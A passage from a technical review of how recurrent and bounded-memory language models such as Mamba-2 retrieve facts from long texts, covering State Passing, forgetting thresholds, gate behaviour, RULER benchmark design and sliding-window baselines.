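That training reduced DeltaNet's accuracy from 49.4% to 22.4% when it had no earlier copy to draw on. Lindqvist and Orvieto suggest that ordinary text does little to train recall, since only 1.7% of the tokens in their sample completed a rare pair that had appeared earlier in the same text. On those tokens, DeltaNet's loss was 0.12 nats higher than full attention's when the pair had last appeared fewer than 512 tokens back, and 0.46 nats higher when it was further back. On other tokens, the difference was 0.04 nats.

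### States that never occurred in training

These distances were all within the training length. On longer texts, many recurrent models fail more completely, and their perplexity rises steeply. The formula that updates the state is the same at token 100,000 as at token 100, so the cause must be the values the state takes.

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, propose the unexplored-states hypothesis. A recurrent model predicts from the current token and its state. If training always starts from an empty state and stops after 2,048 tokens, it covers only states that can arise within 2,048 tokens. A longer text may produce states that never occurred in training, and the model may then predict badly.

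In the 130-million-parameter Mamba-2, the standard deviation of the state's values almost doubled between token 2,048, the end of the training length, and token 8,192. A few heads caused most of the change. Training on longer sequences improved extrapolation, and larger models needed longer sequences. Training on more tokens made extrapolation worse. An 85-million-parameter Mamba-2 trained on 1,024-token sequences extrapolated well at first but no longer did after about 13 billion tokens of training, as if it had overfitted to the states that recurred during training.

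### State Passing

If unfamiliar states are the problem, training that starts from more realistic states should fix it. State Passing does this as follows:

1. Take a trained model and continue training it on sequences of the usual length.
2. Save the final state of each sequence in a batch.
3. Start the sequences in the next batch from these saved states. Because the sequences are in random order, each one begins with a state left over from an unrelated text.
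4. With probability 0.1, start from an empty state instead, so that the model can still handle the beginning of a text.

In Mamba-2, a starting state S_0 adds the term (α_1 α_2 … α_t) S_0 to the state at token t. This term shrinks only as fast as the decay factors α_1, …, α_t reduce it, and the model has to predict well despite it.

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu compared State Passing with three other ways of choosing the starting state. They trained official Mamba-2 models for 100 more steps, about 0.02% of the original training, and measured perplexity on texts of up to 32,000 tokens. Random noise helped the 370-million-parameter model slightly but did not help the larger ones. Noise with the same mean and variance as real final states helped the 370- and 780-million-parameter models a lot but failed on the 1.3-billion-parameter one. State Passing kept perplexity stable in all three models, as did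 starting from the final state of the preceding part of the same document. Methods worked better when their starting states were closer to real ones, as the hypothesis predicts.

With 500 steps, State Passing extended stable perplexity from 2,048 tokens to 128,000. It also worked on Mamba, RWKV-6 and gated linear attention, a form of linear attention with decay. The treated 130-million-parameter model had larger numbers in its state than the original at almost all positions, but their spread barely changed after token 2,048. So changes in the state seem to matter more than how large its numbers are.

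State Passing doesn't train a model to retrieve information from its starting state, because that state comes from an unrelated text, which rarely contains anything that helps predict the new one. The model only has to predict well despite the old content, which it can do by ignoring it.

### Effective Remembrance

To measure how much old text influences a prediction, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu compare the model's probabilities with and without that text. For a prediction after token T, the Effective Remembrance of everything before token t is

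EffRem_T(t) = ½ Σ_v |q(v | x_0, …, x_T) − q(v | x_t, …, x_T)|

where q is the model's probability for each possible next token v. The value is 0 if removing the old text changes nothing, and 1 if the two predictions have no tokens in common. Suppose a model gives "Paris" 0.7 and "Rome" 0.3 with the whole text, but 0.4 and 0.6 without the older part. The Effective Remembrance is ½ (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3.

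They applied the measure at four times the training length. In the models that failed to extrapolate, removing the first few tokens greatly changed predictions thousands of tokens later, though in ordinary text those tokens should hardly affect such distant predictions. State Passing reduced this effect.

A high value therefore does not mean that a model uses its memory well. The measure does not depend on which token actually came next, so either a retrieved fact or interference can produce a high value. The truncation check described earlier can separate the two because it compares losses. A low average on ordinary text doesn't prove that the model cannot retrieve distant facts, since few tokens there depend on them.

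### Stable perplexity without retrieval

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu point out that a model could also keep its perplexity stable by using only the most recent tokens, up to its training length, so they tested retrieval as well. After fine-tuning on 2,048-token texts with the fitted noise, the 780-million-parameter model retrieved a five-digit passkey with perfect accuracy from texts of 256,000 tokens. State Passing also improved results on BABILong, which scatters the facts needed to answer a question through long distracting text. State Passing raised accuracy from 27% to 47% in a copying test on strings of 300 tokens, three times the longest in training.

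Harder retrieval tests gave a different result. Leng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Hierarchical Sparse Attention Models*, write that State Passing and similar training make perplexity stable beyond the training length, but that performance on RULER, a set of synthetic long-text tasks, still drops sharply. They trained a Mamba-2 model of about 240 million parameters with State Passing on 4,000-token texts and fine-tuned it on three RULER tasks. Its scores, in percent, were:

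| Text length | Find one fact | Answer two queries about six facts | Follow a chain of variables | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 99.54 | 15.96 | 80.80 | 65.43 |
| 32K | 1.48 | 1.49 | 0.40 | 1.12 |
| 128K | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The best of the paper's own models, which can look up stored chunks of the earlier text, averaged 85.65% at 128K, so the tasks were not too hard for a model of this size.

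The difference in filler text may explain part of the contrast with the passkey result. The passkey test repeats the same few sentences, which add little new information to the state, while Leng and colleagues hid their facts in varied text from the Pile. The models and the fine-tuning also differed. The stable perplexity that Leng and colleagues cite comes from Buitrago Ruiz and Gu's models, so the comparison does not show both results in a single model.

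In *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization*, Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (2026) report both loss and retrieval accuracy for the same models. They used dropout, which randomly sets some numbers inside the network to zero during training to reduce overfitting. In an 85-million-parameter Mamba-2 trained on 1,000-token texts, dropout made the loss curve much flatter beyond the training length. Yet even with their best variant, accuracy at finding a single fact fell from 88.9% at 1,000 tokens to 76.4% at 2,000 and 30.2% at 4,000.

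A 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba-2 trained further with the same variant retrieved a single fact perfectly from texts of up to 16,000 tokens, eight times its training length. But its score on the full RULER benchmark fell from 50.9% at 2,000 tokens to 13.3% at 16,000. A perfect score on single-fact retrieval therefore doesn't rule out a large loss on harder retrieval.

### When a large state prevents forgetting

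Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Stuffed Mamba* that Mamba-2 models lost even the latest tokens on long texts, although their decay can weaken old content. Official models with 370 million parameters or more retrieved a passkey almost perfectly from texts of up to 8,000 tokens, but did badly beyond 16,000 wherever the passkey was. The researchers concluded that the models had not learned to forget, so old content interfered with new.

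The product of all the later decay factors gives the fraction of the first token's contribution that remains in the state. In one layer of the 370-million-parameter model, three of the eight heads plotted still kept over 99.7% of that contribution after 8,000 tokens. Such a head keeps accumulating content, which would explain why its state continues to change past the training length.

Chen and colleagues then forced the model to forget, without retraining it. One method multiplied every decay factor by 0.9999 and every new contribution by 0.75. Over 8,000 tokens, the first change alone reduces an old contribution to 45% of its strength. Another method subtracted the contributions of all but the last r tokens:

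S_t − (α_(t−r+1) … α_t) S_(t−r)

Both reduced the loss on long texts, although the first worsened predictions on short texts. With the second, each layer's state holds only the last r tokens, so the improvement came from removing memory.

They attribute this to a state that was too large for the training length. If the state can hold everything in a training sequence without much interference, the model can reach a low loss without learning to forget. When they trained a 370-million-parameter model on 512-token sequences, it could forget at first. With more training, it got better at retrieving passkeys within 512 tokens and worse at retrieving them beyond that length.

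They then looked for the shortest training length that taught models of different sizes to forget. A model passed if, on texts of a million tokens, its loss never exceeded twice the highest loss within the training length. The result was close to a straight line:

T_forget = 5.172 N_S − 4.469

where T_forget is in thousands of tokens and N_S is the size of the state in millions of numbers. For the 130-million-parameter model, with 4.8 million numbers, this gives about 20,000 tokens. For the 370-million-parameter model, with 12.9 million, it gives 62,000. The formula cannot hold for very small states, since it gives a negative length for the smallest one they used. For the 780-million-parameter model it predicts 95,000 tokens. Chen and colleagues confirmed that this model extrapolated poorly at training lengths below 128,000, but could not afford to train it on longer texts.

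They interpret the threshold as the point where the text exceeds the state's capacity, which seems doubtful. Lindqvist and Orvieto measured 36 numbers per pair for linear attention. At that rate, 12.9 million numbers could hold about 358,000 random pairs, far more than 62,000 tokens of ordinary text would require. The threshold more likely marks the point where keeping everything begins to hurt the model's predictions more than forgetting does.

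The threshold is also hard to reconcile with State Passing, which needed only 2,048-token sequences. Chen and colleagues also carried states over, by default across 12 sequences, but still found that longer sequences were necessary. Some of the difference may arise because they measured loss on texts about eight times as long as the longest on which Buitrago Ruiz and Gu measured perplexity. Chen and colleagues also give the training length of the official Mamba-2 models as 8,000 tokens, while Buitrago Ruiz and Gu give it as 2,048. The lower figure is probably right, because Gu helped design Mamba-2.

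Models that learned to forget could still retrieve a passkey. With enough training on long texts, the 370-million-parameter model retrieved one almost perfectly from 256,000 tokens. The maximum retrieval distance grew exponentially with the size of the state. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the repetitive filler, which adds almost no information as the text gets longer.

### Where retrieval fails in Mamba

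A model that is given the question before the text needs to store only one answer, so the size of its state should not matter. To look for other causes of failure, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*, gave two Mamba-2 models, with 8 billion and 7.3 billion parameters, a name followed by a phone book, and then asked for that person's number. Each layer's state holds more than a million values, far more than one phone number needs, but accuracy still fell as the phone book grew.

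They then put the word "target" in front of the right entry, which more than doubled the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on long phone books. By comparing the model's calculations with and without the extra word, they could trace where it lost the number.

In Mamba-2, a single number per head, the gate Δ_t, controls both writing and forgetting. The layer multiplies the new association by Δ_t and sets the decay to

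α_t = exp(−a Δ_t)

where a is a learned constant. If a = 1, a gate of 0.001 keeps 99.9% of the state and writes almost nothing, while a gate of 1 writes at full strength and keeps only 37% of the state. To remember one phone number, the gates have to open for its digits and stay nearly closed for every later entry. The layer computes Δ_t from the current token's vector, so that vector must already indicate that the token matters.

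First, Yarden and colleagues checked whether the answer was in the state. They replaced the phone numbers with 20 professions and trained simple classifiers to identify the right profession from the model's state after it had read that profession. The classifiers did better, and succeeded in earlier layers, when the extra word was present. Without it, the model stored less of the answer, so the problem began before the model tried to read the state.

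Next, they changed the gates for only the ten digits of the correct number. Inserting the gate values from the run with the extra word into the run without it raised accuracy almost to the level of the run with the word. The reverse swap lowered accuracy to the level without the word. Multiplying the original gates by a large enough constant made retrieval nearly perfect, and shrinking them brought accuracy close to zero. The rest of the network could therefore keep and read the number if the gates wrote it strongly enough.

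The gates failed to open because the information reached them too late. With the extra word, a classifier could tell from a token's vector that it belonged to the right entry after one or two layers. Without the word, the classifier needed nearly 10 layers, and the gates took several more to reflect the same information. But when the researchers swapped the gates progressively from the first layer up, most of the gain came from the early and middle layers. Some of these layers had already processed the token by the time the gates responded to the name in the question.

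This is strong evidence against capacity as the explanation when the question comes first. It is weaker evidence when the question comes last, because the model cannot select the relevant entry as it reads. Opening the gates wider for every entry would not help, since each opening also erases earlier entries. With a long enough phone book, the counting limit applies however well the gates work.

Yarden and colleagues leave open whether training or the design of the gates causes the problem. The experiments by Jelassi and colleagues suggest that training is the cause, since small Mamba models trained on a similar lookup task answered perfectly when the question came first. Even with the extra word, accuracy still declined somewhat on longer phone books.

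### A diagnostic order

Lengthening a retrieval test usually changes several things at once. It adds material that competes for space, moves the fact further from the question and may take the text beyond the training length. To find out why a model fails, one should vary these separately:

1. Vary the number of stored pairs in a text that is well within the training length, keeping its total length fixed. Ben-Kish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Overflow Prevention Enhances Long-Context Recurrent LLMs*, did this with Falcon-Mamba-Inst-7B, using padding to keep every text at 1,200 tokens. With few pairs, accuracy was slightly above 80%. As the number rose from 15 towards 160, it fell until the model could recall only a few of them. If accuracy falls like this, compare the number of pairs with the calculated capacity. If the number is close to capacity, the state is probably too small.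 If it is far below, the model has probably not learned to use the state, and fine-tuning on the task should help.
2. Vary the distance between the fact and the question, keeping the number of pairs and the total length fixed. A gradual decline suggests that decay or later writing weakens the fact. A sudden drop at a fixed distance suggests a sliding window. Repeat the test with varied text as filler, because a model may cope with repeated sentences and still lose facts among new material.
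3. Vary the total length from below the training length to well above it, keeping the fact at the same short distance from the question. If the model starts to lose even recent facts beyond the training length, its state has probably reached values that it did not learn to handle. State Passing or longer training sequences may help. If it loses only old facts, it has learned to forget, and its perplexity can stay flat.

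Falcon-Mamba's accuracy is at least as likely to fall because the model wasn't trained on the task as because its state overflows, which is the explanation Ben-Kish and colleagues give. Each layer's state has 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 numbers, enough for about 1,800 key-value pairs at 36 numbers each. The keys and values in the task could be up to three tokens long, so each pair would need more than 36 numbers, but 160 pairs should still fit easily.

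If a model fails at the first or second step, two checks can show whether it failed to write the fact to its state or to read it back. The first check marks the fact with a word such as "target" after telling the model what to look for. If accuracy recovers, the model had trouble selecting what to write. The second prompts the model with the exact words that came before the fact. Lindqvist and Orvieto changed the answers in a set of documents and asked models about them. A Kimi Delta Attention model gave the new answer in 14.4% of cases when they asked the original question and in 60.3% when they supplied the four words that preceded the answer, so most of the answers it had seemed to lose were still in its state.

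The scores Leng and colleagues report for Mamba-2 with State Passing suggest failures at both the first and third steps. At 4,000 tokens, the model found a single fact almost every time, but scored only 16% when there were six, far too few to fill its state. At 32,000 tokens, it found a single fact in 1.5% of cases. If the facts were spread evenly through the texts, about one in eight would have been within the last 4,000 tokens, a distance the model handled almost perfectly in shorter texts. It must therefore have lost most of these recent facts too, which State Passing should prevent.

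## Building a retrieval test with RULER

The scores that Leng and colleagues report come from RULER, a program that generates long texts with facts hidden in them and questions about those facts. Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024) built it because the usual needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides one fact in long filler text and ends with a question about it, had become too easy. Most of the 17 models they tested found a single fact almost every time at their claimed context lengths, but did much worse on RULER's harder tasks. A tester can set the length of the text and the number of facts separately. Most of the answers are random, so a model cannot have learned them in training.

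### The 13 tasks

In eight of the tasks, each needle is a sentence that pairs a key with a value, such as "One of the special magic numbers for lemon is: 7381920". A question after the text gives the key and asks for the value. The other five tasks involve tracing variables, counting words or answering questions about documents.

| Task | Example | Demand on a bounded memory |
|---|---|---|
| One needle (3 tasks) | Give the number for "lemon" | Carry one pair to the end of the text |
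| Several keys (3 tasks) | The text also has numbers for "violin" and "harbour"; give the one for "lemon" | Keep similar pairs apart |
| Several values | The text has four numbers for "lemon"; list them all | Add new values without losing old ones |
| Several queries | Give the numbers for "lemon", "violin", "harbour" and "copper" | Keep and retrieve several pairs |
| Variable tracking | X1 = 12345, later X2 = X1, later X3 = X2; list every variable equal to 12345 | Connect facts that are far apart |
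| Common words | List the ten most frequent words in a long list | Keep counts for many words |
| Frequent words | List the three most frequent made-up words in a coded text | Keep counts for many words |
| Question answering (2 tasks) | One paragraph among many unrelated ones says who designed a bridge; name the designer | Keep facts before knowing which will matter |

The three one-needle tasks differ in their filler and their values. The first repeats a few short sentences ("The grass is green. The sky is blue."), as many passkey tests do. The second uses essays by the programmer Paul Graham. The third uses the same essays, but its value is a 32-digit hexadecimal identifier instead of a seven-digit number, so storing it takes up to 128 bits rather than about 23.

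Of the three tasks with several keys, the first adds three distracting needles to the essays, and the other two fill the whole text with needles. If each needle took 25 tokens, a 131,072-token text would contain about 5,200 of them, and storing their seven-digit values alone would take about 120,000 bits. RULER's prompts begin with an instruction to memorise the magic numbers. With only one needle in the text, this helps a recurrent model almost as much as seeing the question first, because only one sentence fits the description. The instruction doesn't help the model choose what to store when every sentence is a needle.

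Layers that use the delta rule could have trouble storing several values for one key. If a Gated DeltaNet layer produces the same key for all four sentences about "lemon", it erases each number as it writes the next, just as it replaced the old meeting time in the earlier example. To keep all four numbers, the model has to give them different keys or store them in different layers or heads.

In the standard version of variable tracking, the text contains a single chain of five variables, so a model can get full marks by listing every variable it finds, without following any links. With a second chain that has a different starting value, the task tests whether the model can follow the links.

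The word-counting tasks need less memory than they seem to. In the common-words task, ten words appear 30 times each and every other word appears 3 times, whatever the length of the text. A window covering half the text would contain each common word about 15 times and each of the others once or twice, which is enough to tell them apart. A window covering 1/32 of the text would contain each common word about once and most of the others not at all.

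In RULER's frequent-words task, a sliding window can hold enough text to find the answer, however long the input is. The word of rank k makes up a share k^(−α)/ζ(α) of the text, where α = 2 and ζ(α) makes the shares add up to 1. RULER replaces the top-ranked word with dots, so the correct answers are the next three words, which make up about 15%, 7% and 4% of the text. The word after them makes up 2.4%. In 2,000 consecutive entries, the third answer would appear about 76 times and the next word about 49 times, so a model with a window of that size could usually pick the right three words. A high score on this task is therefore not evidence that a model uses distant text.

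For question answering, Hsieh and colleagues hide the paragraphs that contain the answer among others from the same dataset. One task uses SQuAD, where a single paragraph is enough, and the other uses HotpotQA, where the model has to combine several. A model may be able to answer some of these questions from its training alone, so testers should also ask them without the documents. As the texts grew longer, the score of Yi-34B, an open model with a claimed context of 200,000 tokens, approached its score with no documents.

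### Scoring and effective length

Hsieh and colleagues generated 500 examples per task at each of six lengths, from 4K to 128K tokens. They measured recall-based accuracy, which *Learning how to Forget* (2026) describes as the fraction of expected strings that appear in the output. A model that outputs three of the four expected numbers scores 75% on that example. Extra wrong answers do not lower the score.

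The overall score at each length is the average score across the 13 tasks. A model's effective length is the longest length at which this average exceeds 85.6%, the score of Llama-2-7B's chat version at 4K, its full context length. GPT-4 scored 87.0% at 64K and 81.2% at 128K, so its effective length was 64K.

The threshold is a convention, and small differences around it can change the result a lot. Llama 3.1 8B scored 84.7% at 64K, so its effective length was 32K. With a threshold one point lower, it would have been 64K. The scores at every length are more informative than the effective length alone. For a bounded-memory model, separate scores for each task are also useful, since a window is enough to solve some of them.

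### Mamba and RWKV

Hsieh and colleagues also tested two recurrent models, Mamba-2.8B and the 7-billion-parameter RWKV-v5. Both scored far below Llama-2-7B at lengths up to 4K and got considerably worse at 8K.

Mamba was trained on lengths of 2K and RWKV on 4K, so the result at 8K does not show that their states were too small. RWKV's low scores up to 4K are stronger evidence of a weakness in retrieval, because those texts were within its training length and it had about as many parameters as Llama-2-7B. Differences in training data could still explain part of the gap between RWKV and Llama-2-7B. Mamba's scores are harder to interpret because it had fewer than half as many parameters as either model.

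### The score a window gets for free

A sliding-window model can find some needles without using any distant text, because they happen to fall inside its window. If the needles are equally likely to be anywhere, a model with window size W reading a text of T tokens should find about a fraction W/T of them this way:

| Text length | W = 512 | W = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 12.5% | 100% |
| 8,192 | 6.3% | 50% |
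| 16,384 | 3.1% | 25% |
| 32,768 | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| 65,536 | 0.8% | 6.3% |
| 131,072 | 0.4% | 3.1% |

If a model with a 512-token window scores about 12.5% on 4,096-token texts, the score is no evidence that it uses distant text. The true baseline is slightly lower because the question takes up part of the window. With 500 examples, a model that uses no distant text would score between 9.6% and 15.4% about 95% of the time, so a score of 14% would not be evidence of distant retrieval either.

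If the model can guess, the baseline is higher:

baseline = c + (1 − c)g

where c is the share of needles inside the window and g is the chance of guessing correctly. With four possible answers and 12.5% coverage, the baseline is 34.4%.

When the model must find four independently placed needles, its expected recall is still 12.5%, because on average an eighth of the needles fall inside the window. All four fall inside it in only 0.02% of the texts, so the share of completely correct answers is a useful second measure.

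The baseline also depends on the needles' positions. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) places a single needle at the start, one third or two thirds of the way through, or at the end. With equal numbers at each position, any sliding-window model could score about 25%, even on a text of a million characters, because the needle at the end is always inside the window.

*HeadMem* (2026) places needles at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the text. A window covering the last 12.5% would include only the one at 90%, and a window covering the last 9% would include none.

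Truncation creates a similar problem. When a text is too long for the model, *HeadMem* cuts out the middle, which leaves the needle in place in 80% of the samples. A model could therefore score 80% on texts it never saw in full. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) warns of the same effect in RULER tests that cut the prompt to fit a model's context window.

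Testers should record the distance between each needle and the question, and report accuracy separately for needles inside and outside the window. An overall accuracy of 12.5% could mean that a model found every needle inside its window and none outside, or that it found one in eight at every distance. RULER reports only one score per task and length, which Hsieh and colleagues list as a limitation, so testers need to add the breakdown themselves.

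The baseline can also help identify what kind of attention a model uses. In RULER's results, the average score of Mistral 7B version 0.2 falls from 93.6% at 4K tokens to 13.8% at 128K. This decline is not evidence about sliding-window attention, because version 0.2 evidently did not have the 4,096-token window of version 0.1. It found 97% of single needles in 32K-token essays, where such a window would cover only 12.5% of the text.

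### Filler, needles and controls

A needle is much easier to find in repeated filler sentences than in essays. At 128K tokens, Qwen2-72B found 96.6% of single needles in the filler but only 56.4% in the essays. Even essays may be too easy, since *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) points out that a needle is easier to retrieve when it is unrelated to the surrounding text.

Adding needles makes the test harder even when the text stays the same length. Yi-34B's accuracy on 256K-token texts fell by about 40 points when needles replaced all the filler. It often returned a value located near the correct one, so it had found roughly the right place but could not pick out the exact key. Asking for eight values instead of one lowered its accuracy by about 15 points.

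At 128K tokens, the base version of Jamba, a hybrid of Mamba and full-attention layers, found a single needle 100% of the time in repeated filler and 86.4% of the time in essays. Its average over all eight needle tasks was 56.9% at 128K, but only 86.4% even at 4K, so part of the weakness was already present in short texts.

Any retrieval test should therefore include texts short enough to fit inside the window. A model that fails on these has some other problem, such as not following the instructions. LWM, a 7-billion-parameter model with a claimed context of one million tokens, scored 82.3% at 4K and was below the threshold at every length, although it lost only 17 points between 4K and 128K, fewer than many of the other models.

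A decline on longer texts does not by itself point to bounded memory. Llama 3.1 70B, which uses full attention, fell from 96.5% at 4K to 66.6% at 128K. GPT-4, whose architecture OpenAI has not published, fell from 96.6% to 81.2%. To estimate how much of a decline comes from the bounded memory, one can compare it with the decline of a full-attention model on the same examples:

extra decline = (B_short − B_long) − (F_short − F_long)

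where B is the accuracy of the bounded-memory model and F that of the full-attention model. If the first falls from 90% to 50% and the second from 95% to 80%, the extra decline is 25 points. The comparison is most convincing when the two models have the same size and training data. The full-attention model also has to support the longer length. Together's version of Llama-2-7B with a 32K context scored 63.0% at 32K and 0.0% at 64K, so comparing against it at 64K would make almost any bounded-memory model look good.

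Prompt format can cause failures that look like memory loss. RULER supplies the start of the answer, such as "The special magic number for lemon mentioned in the provided text is", so that the model continues with the number instead of an explanation. According to NVIDIA's *Long-context*, a guide to its evaluation software, this requires a text-completion interface and may not work for chat or reasoning models. The software therefore has a separate setting for chat models, and scores from the two settings are not directly comparable.

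Variable tracking and the common-words task also put a worked example at the start of the prompt. In a long text, this example falls outside the window, and a sliding-window model may fail because it no longer has the example to follow. Full-attention models can instead copy too much from the example. At 128K tokens, more than 80% of Yi-34B's output on the common-words task was copied from it.

### RULER in 2025 and 2026

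The original RULER no longer leaves the strongest models much room for improvement. *Sabiá-4 Technical Report* (2026) dropped the single-needle test because most current models score above 98% on it. *ACC* (2026) describes performance on RULER as largely saturated, and *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaced RULER's word-counting tasks for the same reason.

RULER's successor, *RULERv2*, starts with basic retrieval and builds up to problems that require a model to use what it has retrieved. All the models in its evaluation scored lower as the context grew longer. In NVIDIA's published scores, GPT-4.1 fell from 91.2% at 8K tokens to 75.2% at one million, and the open model Qwen3-235B-Instruct fell from 87.3% to 36.1%.

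Some newer tests make the needle harder to recognise. In NoLiMa, the question and the needle share almost no words. *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025) gives an example in which Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House and the question is which character has been to Dresden. To answer it, the model has to use the fact that the opera house is in Dresden. Full attention can compare the question with the original sentence, but a recurrent model has to store the sentence before the question appears, in a form that a question about Dresden can retrieve. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* adds a second needle, which in one version contradicts what the model probably learned in training.

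OpenAI's MRCR tests whether a model can tell similar passages apart. *TrajLong* (2026) describes MRCR's texts as long conversations with repeated requests on similar topics and in similar formats. For example, a user might ask for several poems about the sea and later ask for the second one again. In OpenAI's GraphWalks, the model instead gets a list of the connections in a large network and must find, for example, the points exactly three steps from a given point.

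Yen, Mani and colleagues (2026), in *LEAPS*, ran both tests on many open models, along with a set of recall tasks that included three from RULER. The table shows scores in percent for four instruction-tuned models:

| Model | Recall, 8K → 128K | MRCR, 8K → 128K | GraphWalks, 8K → 128K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Linear | 99.2 → 98.4 | 94.3 → 81.5 | 68.5 → 55.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 100.0 → 99.1 | 91.1 → 62.8 | 75.1 → 42.7 |
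| Gemma-4-12B | 99.7 → 94.5 | 73.3 → 29.9 | 42.9 → 33.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 99.8 → 98.5 | 30.4 → 26.7 | 33.4 → 14.0 |

At 128K, the recall scores are within five points of one another, while the MRCR scores range from 26.7% to 81.5%. Kimi-Linear, a hybrid of recurrent and full-attention layers, did best on both of the newer tests at that length.

In the full results, all 11 base models, which had no instruction tuning, scored exactly 0 on MRCR even at 8K, although their recall at that length was between 84.7% and 100%. These models, including the base version of Kimi-Linear, almost certainly scored 0 because they failed to produce the required format. *TrajLong* avoids this problem by rewriting MRCR and GraphWalks as prompts that a base model can continue.

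MRCR also separates stronger models when the texts are longer. Huang and colleagues used its hardest version, with eight needles, and averaged exact-match scores across lengths, giving more weight to longer texts. GPT-5.2 scored 88.2 on texts of 8K to 128K tokens but 47.3 when the range extended to one million. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview fell from 85.0 to 49.7.

RULER is still hard enough for bounded-memory models. If a model scores zero at 128K, as Leng and colleagues' Mamba-2 did, MRCR would add little, and a test with one needle and adjustable filler is more useful for finding out why the model fails. Once a model can retrieve needles from outside its window, the harder tests help show whether it can do more than retrieve them.

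High scores on synthetic tests are weak evidence that a model will do well on real work. Huang and colleagues compared 26 models on basic operations, such as retrieval, and on applications, such as answering questions about code. At lengths up to 128K, the basic scores accounted for 61% of the variation in the application scores. Kimi-K2.6, for example, ranked 18th on the basic operations and 6th on the applications. Hsieh and colleagues describe RULER as a convenient check that should not replace more realistic tests.

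Yen and colleagues also developed tasks in which a fixed-size memory should be enough. In one, the model reads where three different balls lie under five cups on each of 100 tables, then reads a long series of swaps, and then has to locate the balls on one table. Each table has 60 possible arrangements, so recording all 100 takes only about 590 bits no matter how many swaps follow, and a recurrent state has ample room for that. Yet across six such tasks at 128K, Kimi-Linear's average score was barely above that of simple strategies such as guessing, so its difficulty there must be in updating its memory.

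## Comparing bounded-memory models on retrieval

Published models differ in training data and size, not just in how they store text, so comparing two of them reveals little about their memory. For the cleanest comparisons, researchers train several designs from scratch on the same data. Others start with a trained full-attention model and either limit its attention to a window or replace the attention with recurrent layers. The two methods rank windows and recurrent states differently.

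### Mamba and full attention at 8 billion parameters

In *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*, Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues (2024) trained a full-attention transformer, Mamba and Mamba-2 on the same 1.1 trillion tokens. Each model had about 8 billion parameters and was trained on sequences of 4,096 tokens. They also trained the transformer and Mamba-2 on 3.5 trillion tokens, along with a hybrid with 24 Mamba-2 layers and 4 full-attention layers.

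After the longer training, Mamba-2 averaged 54.7 on 12 standard benchmarks, the transformer 53.2 and the hybrid 55.8. But on the phone-book task of Jelassi and colleagues, the transformer made almost no mistakes up to its training length, while Mamba and Mamba-2 began to fail at about 500 tokens after the shorter training. Mamba-2 still failed beyond about 1,000 tokens after the longer training. The Mamba models' wrong answers often shared several digits with the right number, so their states held an approximate record of it. The states had ample room for the numbers, as did those of the Mamba-2 models that Yarden and colleagues tested.

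The longer training did fix a different weakness in Mamba-2. After 1.1 trillion tokens, Mamba-2 scored 29.2% and the transformer 46.3% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing gives 25%. When Waleffe and colleagues removed the lettered options and compared the probabilities of the full answers, the scores were 38.2% and 39.2%. Mamba-2 had learned about as much of the tested material as the transformer but had trouble connecting an answer to its letter. After 3.5 trillion tokens, the gap on the standard version was only 1.4 points.

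RULER shows which kind of retrieval remained difficult. These are scores in percent on 4,096-token texts, after the longer training:

| Task | Transformer | Mamba-2 | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| One needle in repeated filler | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| One needle in essays | 100 | 98.0 | 100 |
| One needle in essays, 32-digit value | 75.3 | 83.0 | 95.8 |
| Four keys in essays | 99.5 | 40.3 | 89.5 |
| Text made of needles, first version | 94.0 | 13.8 | 95.5 |
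| Text made of needles, second version | 58.0 | 5.5 | 96.0 |
| Average of all 13 tasks | 77.6 | 52.1 | 82.0 |

With a single needle, Mamba-2 looks as good as full attention. Three distracting needles cut its score by more than half.

Four full-attention layers were enough to recover the lost retrieval. The hybrid also solved the phone-book task perfectly at lengths up to 5,500 tokens, and a version trained further on 128K-token texts solved it at more than 150,000 tokens. But the hybrid's cache still grows with the text, by 16 KiB per token at 2-byte precision, compared with 512 KiB for this transformer. Its scores therefore don't measure what a bounded memory can do.

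The hybrid also did worse than the transformer on some natural tasks. In the versions extended to 32K tokens, the hybrid scored 41.9 on HotpotQA and the transformer scored 48.2. Waleffe and colleagues suspect that irrelevant documents sometimes disrupt the recurrent states.

### Samba and a model with only windows

In *Samba*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested a hybrid of Mamba layers and sliding-window attention layers with a 2,048-token window. Samba has no full-attention layers, so its memory is bounded. They compared a 1.7-billion-parameter Samba with a 1.6-billion-parameter model that had Mistral's architecture and only sliding-window attention. They trained both on the same 230 billion tokens.

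The Samba paper fine-tuned Samba and a windows-only model on passkey retrieval for 500 steps, using 4,096-token texts. Samba was almost perfect after 150 steps and could find the passkey in texts of up to 256,000 tokens. The windows-only model's training loss also fell almost to zero. However, it stayed at about 30% overall and could not retrieve anything beyond 4,000 tokens, so its 30% must come from passkeys that were still nearby.

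Perplexity did not reflect this difference. In a separate comparison of models with about 1.3 billion parameters, Ren and colleagues increased the text length from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens. Perplexity fell by about 5% in both models, from 7.60 to 7.21 in a windows-only model and from 7.32 to 6.96 in Samba.

Samba's memory was less general than its passkey result suggests. Before fine-tuning, Samba retrieved passkeys about as badly as the windows-only model, and after fine-tuning it still could not retrieve phone numbers from outside its window. The recurrent layers could carry a fact over a long distance, but the model had learned to do this only for passkeys. After 100 steps of training on the phone-book task itself, a 3.8-billion-parameter Samba came close to the full-attention Llama-2-7B on phone books of up to 4,096 tokens and outperformed it on longer ones.

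### Converting a full-attention model

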